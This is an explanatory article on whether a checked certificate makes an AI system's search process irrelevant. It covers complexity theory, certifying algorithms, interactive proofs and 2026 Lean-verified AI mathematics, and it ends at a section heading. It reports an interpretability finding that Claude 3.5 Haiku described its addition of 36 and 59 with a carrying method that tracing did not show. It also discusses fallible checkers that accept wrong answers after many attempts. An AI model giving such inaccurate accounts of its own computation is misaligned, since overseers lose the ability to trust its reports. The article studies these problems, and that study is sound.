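# Whether a checkable certificate must reflect how an AI actually found its answer

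## Certificates, explanations and how an answer was found

In computer science, a certificate is material that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm a stated property of that answer without redoing the work of finding it. Some authors call it a witness or a proof. The checker is the program, procedure or person that accepts or rejects the answer, and the prover is whatever supplies the answer and its certificate. Programmers adopted the idea to protect against bugs in ordinary software. It matters for artificial intelligence because a neural network can reach a correct answer by steps that nobody, including its developers, can follow, and a good certificate might make it unnecessary to follow them.

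The equation 8051 = 83 × 97 is a small case. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls being asked to factor 8051 in a school contest around 1960, with five minutes and no calculator. Trial division would have worked, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to the square root, just under 90. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick instead, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², a difference of squares that factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Fermat's method makes this systematic by trying successive whole numbers u above √n until u² − n is a square.

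Suppose three contestants factor 8051. One divides by each prime in turn and reaches 83 at the twenty-third. Another uses Fermat's method and succeeds at the first attempt, because 90 is the first whole number above √8051 and 90² − 8051 = 7². The third remembers the factors from an old contest paper and does no arithmetic. A system's search process is everything it does, internally and externally, to arrive at its answer. These three search processes have almost nothing in common, but the contestants all write down the same two factors, and a judge who multiplies 83 by 97 has the same grounds for accepting each answer.

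Accepting a certificate establishes only that the checked condition holds, and even in arithmetic that can fall short of what the user wanted. The judge learns that 83 and 97 multiply to 8051, but not that they are prime. If the contest required prime factors, the judge would also need to test whether each number is prime, and dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7 would be enough.

### Finding and checking

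Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they require, treats factoring as a search problem. A search problem consists of a relation R(x, y) between inputs x and candidate answers y. Given x, the task is to find some y for which R(x, y) holds, or report that none exists. For factoring, x is a number n, y is a pair (a, b), and R holds when a and b are both greater than 1 and ab = n.

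Theorists mostly care about relations where y is not much longer than x and a program can check whether R(x, y) holds in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Factoring qualifies, because schoolbook multiplication of two k-digit numbers takes about k² single-digit products. Multiplying two 65-digit factors takes 4,225 of them, while trial division on the resulting 130-digit number could try something like 10⁶⁵ candidates before reaching the smaller factor.

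P is the class of yes/no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. These questions have the form "is there a y such that R(x, y) holds?" One example is "does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 50?", where any such factor would be a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself.

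Restricting the problem to yes/no questions loses little. Someone who knew that 8051 was composite and could get instant answers to questions about ranges of factors could find the factor 83 in at most seven questions by halving the range each time. A similar method, which builds up y one bit at a time, works for every search relation of this kind. So if P = NP, a computer could find in polynomial time anything it could check in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, some relations are easy to check but have no polynomial-time search method that succeeds on every input.

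Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The conjecture is also about worst cases, so even if it is true, most of the inputs people care about could still be easy. How much work a method takes can depend heavily on the input. Fermat's method factors 8051 quickly, but for 8049 = 3 × 2683 it has to try 1,254 values of u to reach 1343² − 1340². Trial division finds the factor 3 of 8049 on its second attempt.

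A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the difficulty of factoring either, because nobody has shown factoring to be among the hardest problems in NP. The evidence that it is hard comes from experience, and that evidence has changed. Pomerance reprints a 1984 remark that a Cray computer at Sandia had just factored 2²⁵¹ − 1 in 32 hours. The search had once been estimated to take about 10²⁰ years with conventional machines and traditional algorithms. Even the running times of the methods he describes are partly guesswork. His figure for two of the older ones, about exp(√(2 log n log log n)) steps, rests on the assumption that certain numbers arising in the calculation behave as if they were random. People used these methods anyway. If a run ends with the claim that d divides n, one division can test it without a theorem about the method.

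Certificates are also useful for problems in P, where an answer is easy to find but the program that finds it might be wrong. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) starts with the problem of deciding whether a graph is bipartite, which means that its vertices can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. A conventional program outputs only yes or no, so the user cannot tell whether a bug produced the answer. A certifying program takes an input x and outputs a certificate w along with its answer y, and a separate checker examines the triple (x, y, w). The certificate is the colouring if the answer is yes, and a cycle with an odd number of edges if the answer is no. An odd cycle rules out a valid colouring because colours have to alternate around a cycle, and with an odd number of edges two neighbours must share a colour.

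The user does not have to know how the program found the cycle, or even that every non-bipartite graph contains one. But McConnell and colleagues ask that the user be able to understand easily why w proves that y is correct, in addition to asking that the checker be simple.

### What a system can attach to an answer

The odd cycle is a statement about the graph, and it would be equally good evidence if it had come from another program or from a guess. A system can also attach texts about what it did. An explanation is an account of the reasoning that led to the answer, and a log records the steps of the computation as they took place. In factoring 8051, the certificate is the pair 83 and 97, which is also the answer. An explanation might be "I noticed that it is 49 short of 8100". A log of trial division by primes would list twenty-two divisions that left a remainder and one that did not.

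Language models, the systems behind chatbots, blur the distinction between explaining an answer and finding it. Many of them write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it is also part of the computation, because the model takes its own earlier words as input when it produces the next one. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, shows that such text can affect accuracy. Dalton compared versions of one openly released model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from three successive training stages. Each version wrote out its reasoning on addition problems, and Dalton fed that text to the other versions before asking for the sum. Text from the last version, which came after training with automatically checked rewards, gave all three versions higher accuracy than text from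 the earlier ones.

A chain of thought is still not a log of the computation, because the network does a great deal of arithmetic between one word and the next that never appears in the text. An explanation written after the answer is even less closely tied to how the answer was found. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a further computation with that answer as part of the input. This computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, but it could just as well construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

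Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether a written solution is correct. It is distinct from faithfulness, which is agreement between the stated reasoning and the computation that produced the answer.

The contestant who remembered the factors of 8051 can give working that is legible but not faithful. Asked how he got the answer, he writes that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. A reader can verify in seconds that each step is correct, but the contestant made up this working after recalling the factors.

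A record of a computation can be faithful without being legible. Suppose a program tests whether a 40-vertex graph containing a triangle is bipartite by trying all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) two-colourings of its vertices. It prints each colouring with an edge whose ends share a colour, and finally prints "no". The printout matches the computation line for line, but nobody could read it all to check whether the program had skipped a case. The triangle alone would convince a reader at a glance that the graph isn't bipartite, whether or not the program ever singled it out.

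The two properties also call for different tests. One can measure legibility by giving readers correct and incorrect solutions and counting their mistakes. Testing faithfulness requires some access to the computation, and *What Would Falsify It?* explains why. Suppose a change to the input is known to alter a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions the change. The transcript doesn't show whether the computation that produced the explanation never used the relevant feature or used it without naming it.

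### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an example in which they had some of that access. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer.

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes their method. The researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate certain blocks of the network, put it in place of those blocks, and trace the steps of the computation in the resulting "replacement model". The units they trace, called features, each respond to some recognisable property of the text. To find out what the addition features respond to, they recorded each feature's activity on 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

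Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 along parallel routes. One route estimates the sum at low precision. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another route handles only the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

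The model wrote that it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. When the researchers traced how it computed 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same rough and last-digit features as before. The account is legible and the sum is right, but the tracing showed a different procedure. The account is partly accurate, since the model does seem to have memorised what 6 and 9 make, as the school method also requires, but the carrying and the column of tens are false. Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed during training without anybody describing it.

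The tracing took place in an approximation of the model, so it is useful to check the result by other means. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its own neurons instead of a trained substitute. Across 10,000 additions, they found neurons for each of the ten digits whose contribution separates sums ending in that digit from all other sums. These neurons scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also found neurons for the tens digit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Llama-3.1-8B as several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together single out an answer. These findings support the claim about how models add, but Anthropic's evidence for the claim about self-description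 was one exchange with one model.

(Papers on circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, also use the word "faithfulness", for something else. Arora and colleagues define it as (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)). Here m(M) is the full model's score on a task, m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit C stays at its average value, and m(∅) is the score when every unit does. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Nothing the model writes about itself enters into it.)

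Researchers disagree about how language models do arithmetic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into two camps, one that finds proper algorithms and another that finds a "bag of heuristics". The first camp includes reports of components that route carries in models of about seven billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B. If some models do propagate carries, "I carried the 1" could be a fair description of how one of them added but a false description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

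Dalton is more sceptical about the whole line of work. According to Dalton, no circuit yet found for addition lets researchers change an output digit, update the carry to match and leave the rest of the sum intact, so these circuits may be incidental to what the models do. In Dalton's own experiments, simple classifiers could read the carry from Olmo's internal activity, but pushing the activity in the direction they indicated did not change the carry properly. A more elaborate method of swapping internal states produced the predicted sum in 12.5% of 64 test pairs at the last training stage and 1.6% at the first, and a cruder swap never produced it. Dalton says these failures may reflect the methods as much as the model. They do mean that a carry could be present in a network without showing up in a traced circuit.

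The Anthropic result holds up reasonably well against this because it had some support from intervention. The feature for 6 plus 9 also fires on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 plus 9. So the last-digit route does help determine the model's outputs, but it is less certain that the published graph shows everything the model does to compute 36 + 59.

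Models may still be able to describe themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to say which inputs activate given internal features of the original. On features it had not seen in training, its descriptions scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, compared with 40 for a method that questions the model without training it. But the training required reference descriptions that other interpretability tools had to produce first.

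A person who only wants the sum of 36 and 59 can add the numbers and ignore the model's explanation of how it did so. The explanation matters more to someone who wants to know how the model would do on twenty-digit numbers, since the school method works at any length and a pair of features for "near 36" and "near 60" may not. Anybody can check a sum in full, but much of what people want from AI systems is harder to check. When an AI system supplies an answer with a certificate that a checker accepts, is that enough to use the answer safely, or must one also know how the system found it?

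## The argument that a sound check makes the search irrelevant

Complexity theory offers some support for the view that a good enough check is all the user needs. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it rejects wrong answers whatever the prover does, except with a stated small probability.
2. The checked condition covers everything the user wants of the answer.
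3. Neither the prover's choice among valid answers nor a refusal to answer can harm the user.
4. The search had no harmful effects of its own.
5. The user infers nothing from acceptance about how the system behaves elsewhere.

Conclusion: how the system found the answer does not matter to using it.

Theorems about checkers support only the premise about soundness. The case for that premise is much stronger than the case for the others, because somebody has proved soundness for many kinds of answer. The theorems don't show whether a user asked for factors when he needed prime factors, whether a scheduling program picked the timetable that suits its maker from thousands of valid ones, whether a system broke into somebody's computer to look up the answer, or whether a user can infer from a system's correct factoring that it will give honest medical advice. Each of those questions needs a separate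 test.

### Why soundness covers every search

A checker V takes an input x and a claimed answer y, exchanges messages with a prover, and then accepts or rejects. Its quality depends on two numbers, c and s.

- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, whenever y is a right answer for x, V accepts with probability at least c after its exchange with P.
- Soundness: for every prover P* and every y that is a wrong answer for x, V accepts with probability at most s after its exchange with P*.

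The probabilities come from V's coin tosses, not from any assumption about typical provers. If the prover just sends a certificate w and V tosses no coins, perfect soundness means that whenever y is wrong, V rejects (x, y, w) for every w. The judge who multiplies 83 by 97 is a checker of this kind, with s = 0.

The soundness bound doesn't depend on the search because it holds "for every prover." A prover is any rule that fixes the next message given the messages so far, no matter where the rule came from or how long it takes to apply. This includes the contestant who divides by primes, the one who remembers the factors, a cheat who hopes the judge will multiply carelessly, and a neural network with everything that goes on inside it. V's chance of accepting a wrong answer is therefore at most s, whichever of them supplied it.

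Completeness requires only that some prover succeed. A poor search may never find an answer, or may find one without a certificate, so the quality of the search strongly affects whether the user gets anything.

An error of s = 1/3 would be too high for most purposes, but the user can run the check repeatedly with fresh coin tosses and accept only if every run accepts. Twenty runs reduce the error to (1/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion.

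### Certifying algorithms

Suppose a program outputs 3 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21. It is easy to check that 3 divides both numbers, but a bug might have made the program miss a larger divisor. A certifying program also outputs two multipliers, 3 and −2, which give 3·21 − 2·30 = 3. Any number that divides both 21 and 30 must also divide this difference, which is 3. No number larger than 3 divides 3, so the answer is correct.

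Most programs would get the multipliers from an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which McConnell and colleagues mention as an early example of the idea. A program that tried multipliers at random might instead return 3 = 5·30 − 7·21, which would prove the claim equally well.

The certificates for bipartite graphs also take little computation to produce. The program colours one vertex red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour each vertex was coloured from. In a ring of five vertices, numbered in order, it colours vertex 1 red, 2 and 5 green, then 3 and 4 red. The edge between 3 and 4 joins two red vertices, so the program traces their colours back along 3–2–1 and 4–5–1 and outputs the resulting cycle of five edges. On a bipartite graph no such clash occurs, and the program outputs the colouring.

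McConnell and colleagues point out that because users do not need to know how a program finds its certificate, the program can be as complicated as its designer likes, even too complicated for users to understand. They were writing in 2010 about software written by people, but the same reasoning applies to a neural network.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of its correctness can be made "weakly certifying" without becoming slower by more than a constant factor.

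The word "weakly" concerns programs that rely on a precondition, which is a requirement on the input. For example, binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. Suppose it reports that 7 is not in the list and, as its certificate, points to two neighbouring entries, 5 and 9. 7 can then be in the list only if the list isn't sorted. The certificate proves that either the input broke the precondition or the answer is right, but not which. A strongly certifying program would also prove which, and it would have to halt on every input, while a weakly certifying one need only halt on inputs that meet the precondition.

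McConnell and colleagues show that some problems have no strongly certifying algorithm. They call the construction behind their general result artificial, and for many problems nobody has yet found a natural certificate. A universal construction might have the program output its own text, a proof that this text is correct, and a record of the run for the checker to go through. But that record shows how the program found the answer. The construction also requires a correctness proof for the program, which nobody has for a large language model. The general result therefore helps little with neural networks, and the useful cases are those where the answer has its own certificate, like the multipliers for 30 and 21.

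### Interactive proofs

Some claims seem to have no short written certificate. Suppose a prover claims that exactly 3 settings of a formula's variables make it true. A list of 3 such settings shows there are at least 3, but it does not rule out a fourth. In an interactive proof, the checker can check the count by tossing coins and questioning the prover.

The small formula "x₁ or x₂" shows how, with true written as 1 and false as 0. The polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up g over all four settings counts the ones that make the formula true. The correct total is 3, but in this example a dishonest prover claims 4. All arithmetic from here on is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

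The checker asks for the polynomial g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The true one is X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it has to send a different polynomial, perhaps 2X + 1. The checker then picks a random number r between 0 and 100 and asks the prover to justify its polynomial's value at r. The lines 2X + 1 and X + 1 meet only at X = 0, so with probability 100/101 the prover has a new false claim to defend, this time about a sum over one variable. If r = 5, it has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 11, when it is really 6. The same step replaces the second variable with a random number, and the checker can then compute g at the chosen point itself. The prover succeeds only if a false line meets the true one at one of the two random numbers, so its chance is at most 2/101.

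The bound is nd/p for n variables, polynomials of degree at most d in each variable, and a prime p in place of 101. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, but the checker needs only 100 rounds. The bound holds however clever the prover is, because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published an extension of this method that proves IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers a prover can demonstrate to a polynomial-time checker through such an exchange. PSPACE is the class of yes/no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and also questions such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, so a checker can use answers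 from a far more capable prover without trusting it, provided the question has an exact mathematical form.

### When the prover's computing power matters

Cryptographers use the word "argument" for a protocol that is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, whereas an interactive proof is sound against every prover.

Many arguments rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. The prover first sends the hash of a long, specially encoded proof. The checker then asks to see a few randomly chosen places in the proof. To change the proof after hearing the questions, the prover would need a second file with the same hash. Files that share a hash exist, because there are more files than hashes, but the best general method of finding two takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations of the function. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai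 and Xi, 2026) credits Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali with the first arguments that let a very fast checker verify any NP statement. Engineers now widely use descendants of those arguments.

Whether the prover can break the hash function matters here too. It is safe to assume that most software today can't, but less safe to assume this of systems that do original research in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how fast any algorithm could solve a certain problem. The claimed result doesn't break any hash function, and experts had only begun to study it. But arguments are sound only if certain computations are infeasible, and an AI system might be the first to discover that one of them is feasible.

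### Computations that depend on human judgement

Many tasks for AI systems have no exact definition of a right answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a passage in a long legal contract is correct if a human expert would judge it correct. Reading the whole contract is expensive, so they ask whether a single untrusted prover can convince a checker who consults the expert only a few times.

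The protocols treat the expert as an oracle O, a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. The rest of the evaluation has to be formalised as a circuit C of logic gates, some of which send questions to the oracle. The prover claims that Cᴼ(x) = 1 for the contract x. The protocols are "doubly efficient", meaning that the prover runs in polynomial time and the checker runs much faster.

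Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such protocol can work for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on all the oracle's answers, a single false answer can change it, so the checker has to repeat every question. Chen and colleagues therefore assume some structure. In their main setting, the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

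The prover first works out the full list of questions and answers and sends checksums, short summaries that stop it from changing the list later. It then proves that the circuit outputs 1 on some list close to this one, using a type of protocol that requires the checker to read only a few entries. The checker sends the questions in those entries to the real oracle and compares the answers. It also makes the prover show that the computation would really have sent these questions, which takes several stages when later questions depend on earlier answers. Because of robustness, a few false answers can't change the output, and the checker is likely to catch a prover that falsifies many.

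The checker's running time and the number of questions it needs depend on how robust the computation is. Suppose the computation involves ℓ questions to the expert in d successive levels, through a circuit of depth D, on an input of length n. Against a prover of unlimited power, the checker runs in time about σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) and needs about σd/ε questions, where σ controls the soundness error and the formulas omit logarithmic factors. Against polynomial-time provers, the time falls to about 1/ε + n and the number of questions to about 1/ε. If a computation involves a million questions and ε is 1%, then 1/ε is only 100, although the omitted constants could be large. These theorems describe how the running time and number of questions grow, and they give no measured times for a real model as the prover.

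A contract that is acceptable only if all k of its clauses are acceptable is not robust, because one bad clause changes the result. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. If m people judge each clause, changing the result takes about m/2 altered answers out of mk, which is a fraction of 1/(2k). So ε has to be below 1/(2k), and a checker that asks 1/ε questions asks more than 2k of them. Having one expert read every clause would take less work. The checker does save work on judgements that depend on the answers overall, such as whether most of a long report is accurate, but not on documents that one sentence can ruin.

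The other setting in the paper avoids this problem by assuming that the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, so the checker needs to ask only one question. A database can be rewritten in this form, as long as someone trustworthy evaluates the polynomial for the checker, but there is no obvious reason to think human judgement has this form.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

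The argument has had its largest trial in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. The company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the families. Outsiders could not run the model and knew little about its search.

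Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. According to OpenAI's notes to the collection, roughly 42% of the main results have one. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. If it accepts, the proof establishes the proposition as written in Lean, relative to the definitions and axioms in use, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains. The kernel does not check whether that proposition is the theorem people had in mind.

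The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for most of her career, and she could not read the paper without help from an AI. Aaronson was still "pretty sure" that the proof was right, and he pointed to the certificate.

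Another prominent result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and makes the same claim for two wider families of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions and certain Hecke L-functions. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) reports that the repository describes a Lean version of the zeta and Dirichlet claims. That paper builds on the zeta claim but treats it as a hypothesis, so its own theorem will stand even if OpenAI's proof fails.

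A label saying that a result has a Lean proof is weaker evidence than a successful run of the checker. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and found 19 labelled as having their main result formalised, but warns that the labels do not show that the code compiles. For one family of nine manuscripts, the Lean files covered only supporting lemmas from four.

The errors found so far are mostly in work without Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's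 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries about the majority without Lean proofs.

This is roughly what one would expect if the Lean check is sound. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the formalised results may also have been easier to get right, and few people have read either kind closely. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one with a Lean verification.

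The zeta result has had the most outside scrutiny. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists have worked through the proof and found that it combines well-known ideas in a surprising way. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the bound to below 7/8 and has its own Lean formalisation. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gives another proof, with a weaker bound of 599/600, developed from a human idea and a first draft by GPT-6.1 Sol.

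Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. If it is right, the 7/8 bound for the zeta function follows at once. He published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran these on an inert export of the code, in case the original files contained something malicious. So they did not rely on the prover's good faith or on any single checker. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most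 famous problem* reports that mathematicians expected to spend months learning how the proof works, but they accepted the theorem without waiting for that.

Physicists did something similar with OpenAI's claim that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five accepted the claim on 10 November after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. The committee wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

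The written paper may not describe the proof that the checker accepted. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two differ. At one point the paper's estimate requires four additional derivatives, while the Lean version uses five. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports. If so, readers can rely on the code to know that the theorem is true, but the paper's explanation of why it is true is a different argument that the checker never checked.

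None of this checking confirms what OpenAI has said about the search. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but a Lean proof would look the same if a thousand agents had worked on it for a month. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

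### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science made a similar distinction before proof checkers existed. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how a scientist comes to think of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, which is how the scientist shows others that it deserves acceptance. He assigned discovery to psychology and justification to the theory of knowledge. The standard illustration is August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because of how benzene behaves, not because of the daydream.

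The main objection is that in empirical science, how researchers found a hypothesis can change how well the evidence supports it. Suppose a researcher tests twenty useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful trial will be far too confident that the drug works. To weigh the evidence properly, the reader has to know about the other nineteen trials, which are part of the search.

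The objection fails for proofs that a sound checker has accepted. OpenAI's model may have failed on thousands of problems, but that doesn't weaken a proof that the Lean kernel accepts, because the kernel would reject a wrong proof whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth.

The objection does apply to the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and writes correct proofs for 400 and wrong proofs for the rest. A careful reviewer who passes every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 180 wrong proofs, so almost a third of the accepted results would be false. If the model had attempted only 500 problems and still solved 400, the reviewer would have accepted 5 wrong proofs. Infobae reports that Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which by the company's own account number in the thousands. That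 list would be evidence about how likely the published proofs without Lean versions are to be correct.

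## Checkers that can be fooled, and why the search then matters

Most checkers that people use on AI outputs have no soundness theorem. For example, a programmer runs thirty tests on a program, or a company has a second language model grade a report. Checkers like these accept some wrong answers, so the same verdict can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the AI searched for its answer.

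Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. One system submits a single candidate per problem and is right half the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts on average 475 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so about 99% of accepted answers are right. Another system can't solve the problem but submits 500 independent wrong candidates. The probability that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and any accepted answer is wrong. A user who sees only the accepted answer can't tell which system it came from.

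### Repeated attempts

More attempts do not always make an acceptance less trustworthy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the rate at which the checker accepts right answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and the checker accepts it at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system makes N independent attempts and hands over a random one of those accepted, the user gets a right answer with probability

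(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts an answer at all. The first does not depend on N. For the system that is right half the time, a/s is 0.475/0.48 whether it makes one attempt or 500. A user who knew p would not need to count the attempts.

But p varies from problem to problem, and users rarely know it. Suppose that for half of its problems, a system has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt, and that it can't solve the rest. With one attempt per problem, an accepted answer is right about 97% of the time. With up to 500 attempts, the figure falls to just under 50%, because the system gets a wrong answer accepted on nearly every problem it can't solve. The probability that an accepted answer is right also depends on how many attempts the checker rejected first. It is 97% if the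 checker accepts the first attempt, but about 13% if it rejects nine and accepts the tenth, because after nine rejections the problem is probably one the system can't solve.

Iyengar's data suggest that this kind of mixture is realistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

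Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to get an answer accepted, and asked human experts to reassess a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models that reassessed the answers found between a quarter and a half as many errors. Rao and colleagues are partly concerned with "lucky guesses", where the final answer is right but the reasoning is broken, so these percentages may overstate how often the final answer was wrong.

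The rate f also depends on the model being checked. Iyengar ran a fixed test suite on programs that 17 models wrote for the same set of problems, and used a more thorough suite to establish which programs were correct. The fixed suite accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A developer who measures f on one model and then switches to a better one may be relying on a figure that is far too low. For checkers that output a score, Iyengar found that the difference went away after resetting the pass mark so that each model's right answers passed equally often, but a pass/fail test suite has no pass mark to reset.

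Repeating a fallible check may not help much. A randomised checker uses fresh coin tosses each time, so its runs are independent, but language models acting as judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems that eight such judges had graded. On average, the judges accepted about half of them. If they had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, though, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

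Errors can also accumulate in a system that keeps its accepted results and builds on them. *NOVA* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which such a system keeps searching with a fixed false-acceptance rate. Invalid results can then enter the collection faster than new genuine ones, and because the collection influences what the system generates next, the system may keep producing the same errors.

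### Fresh random challenges

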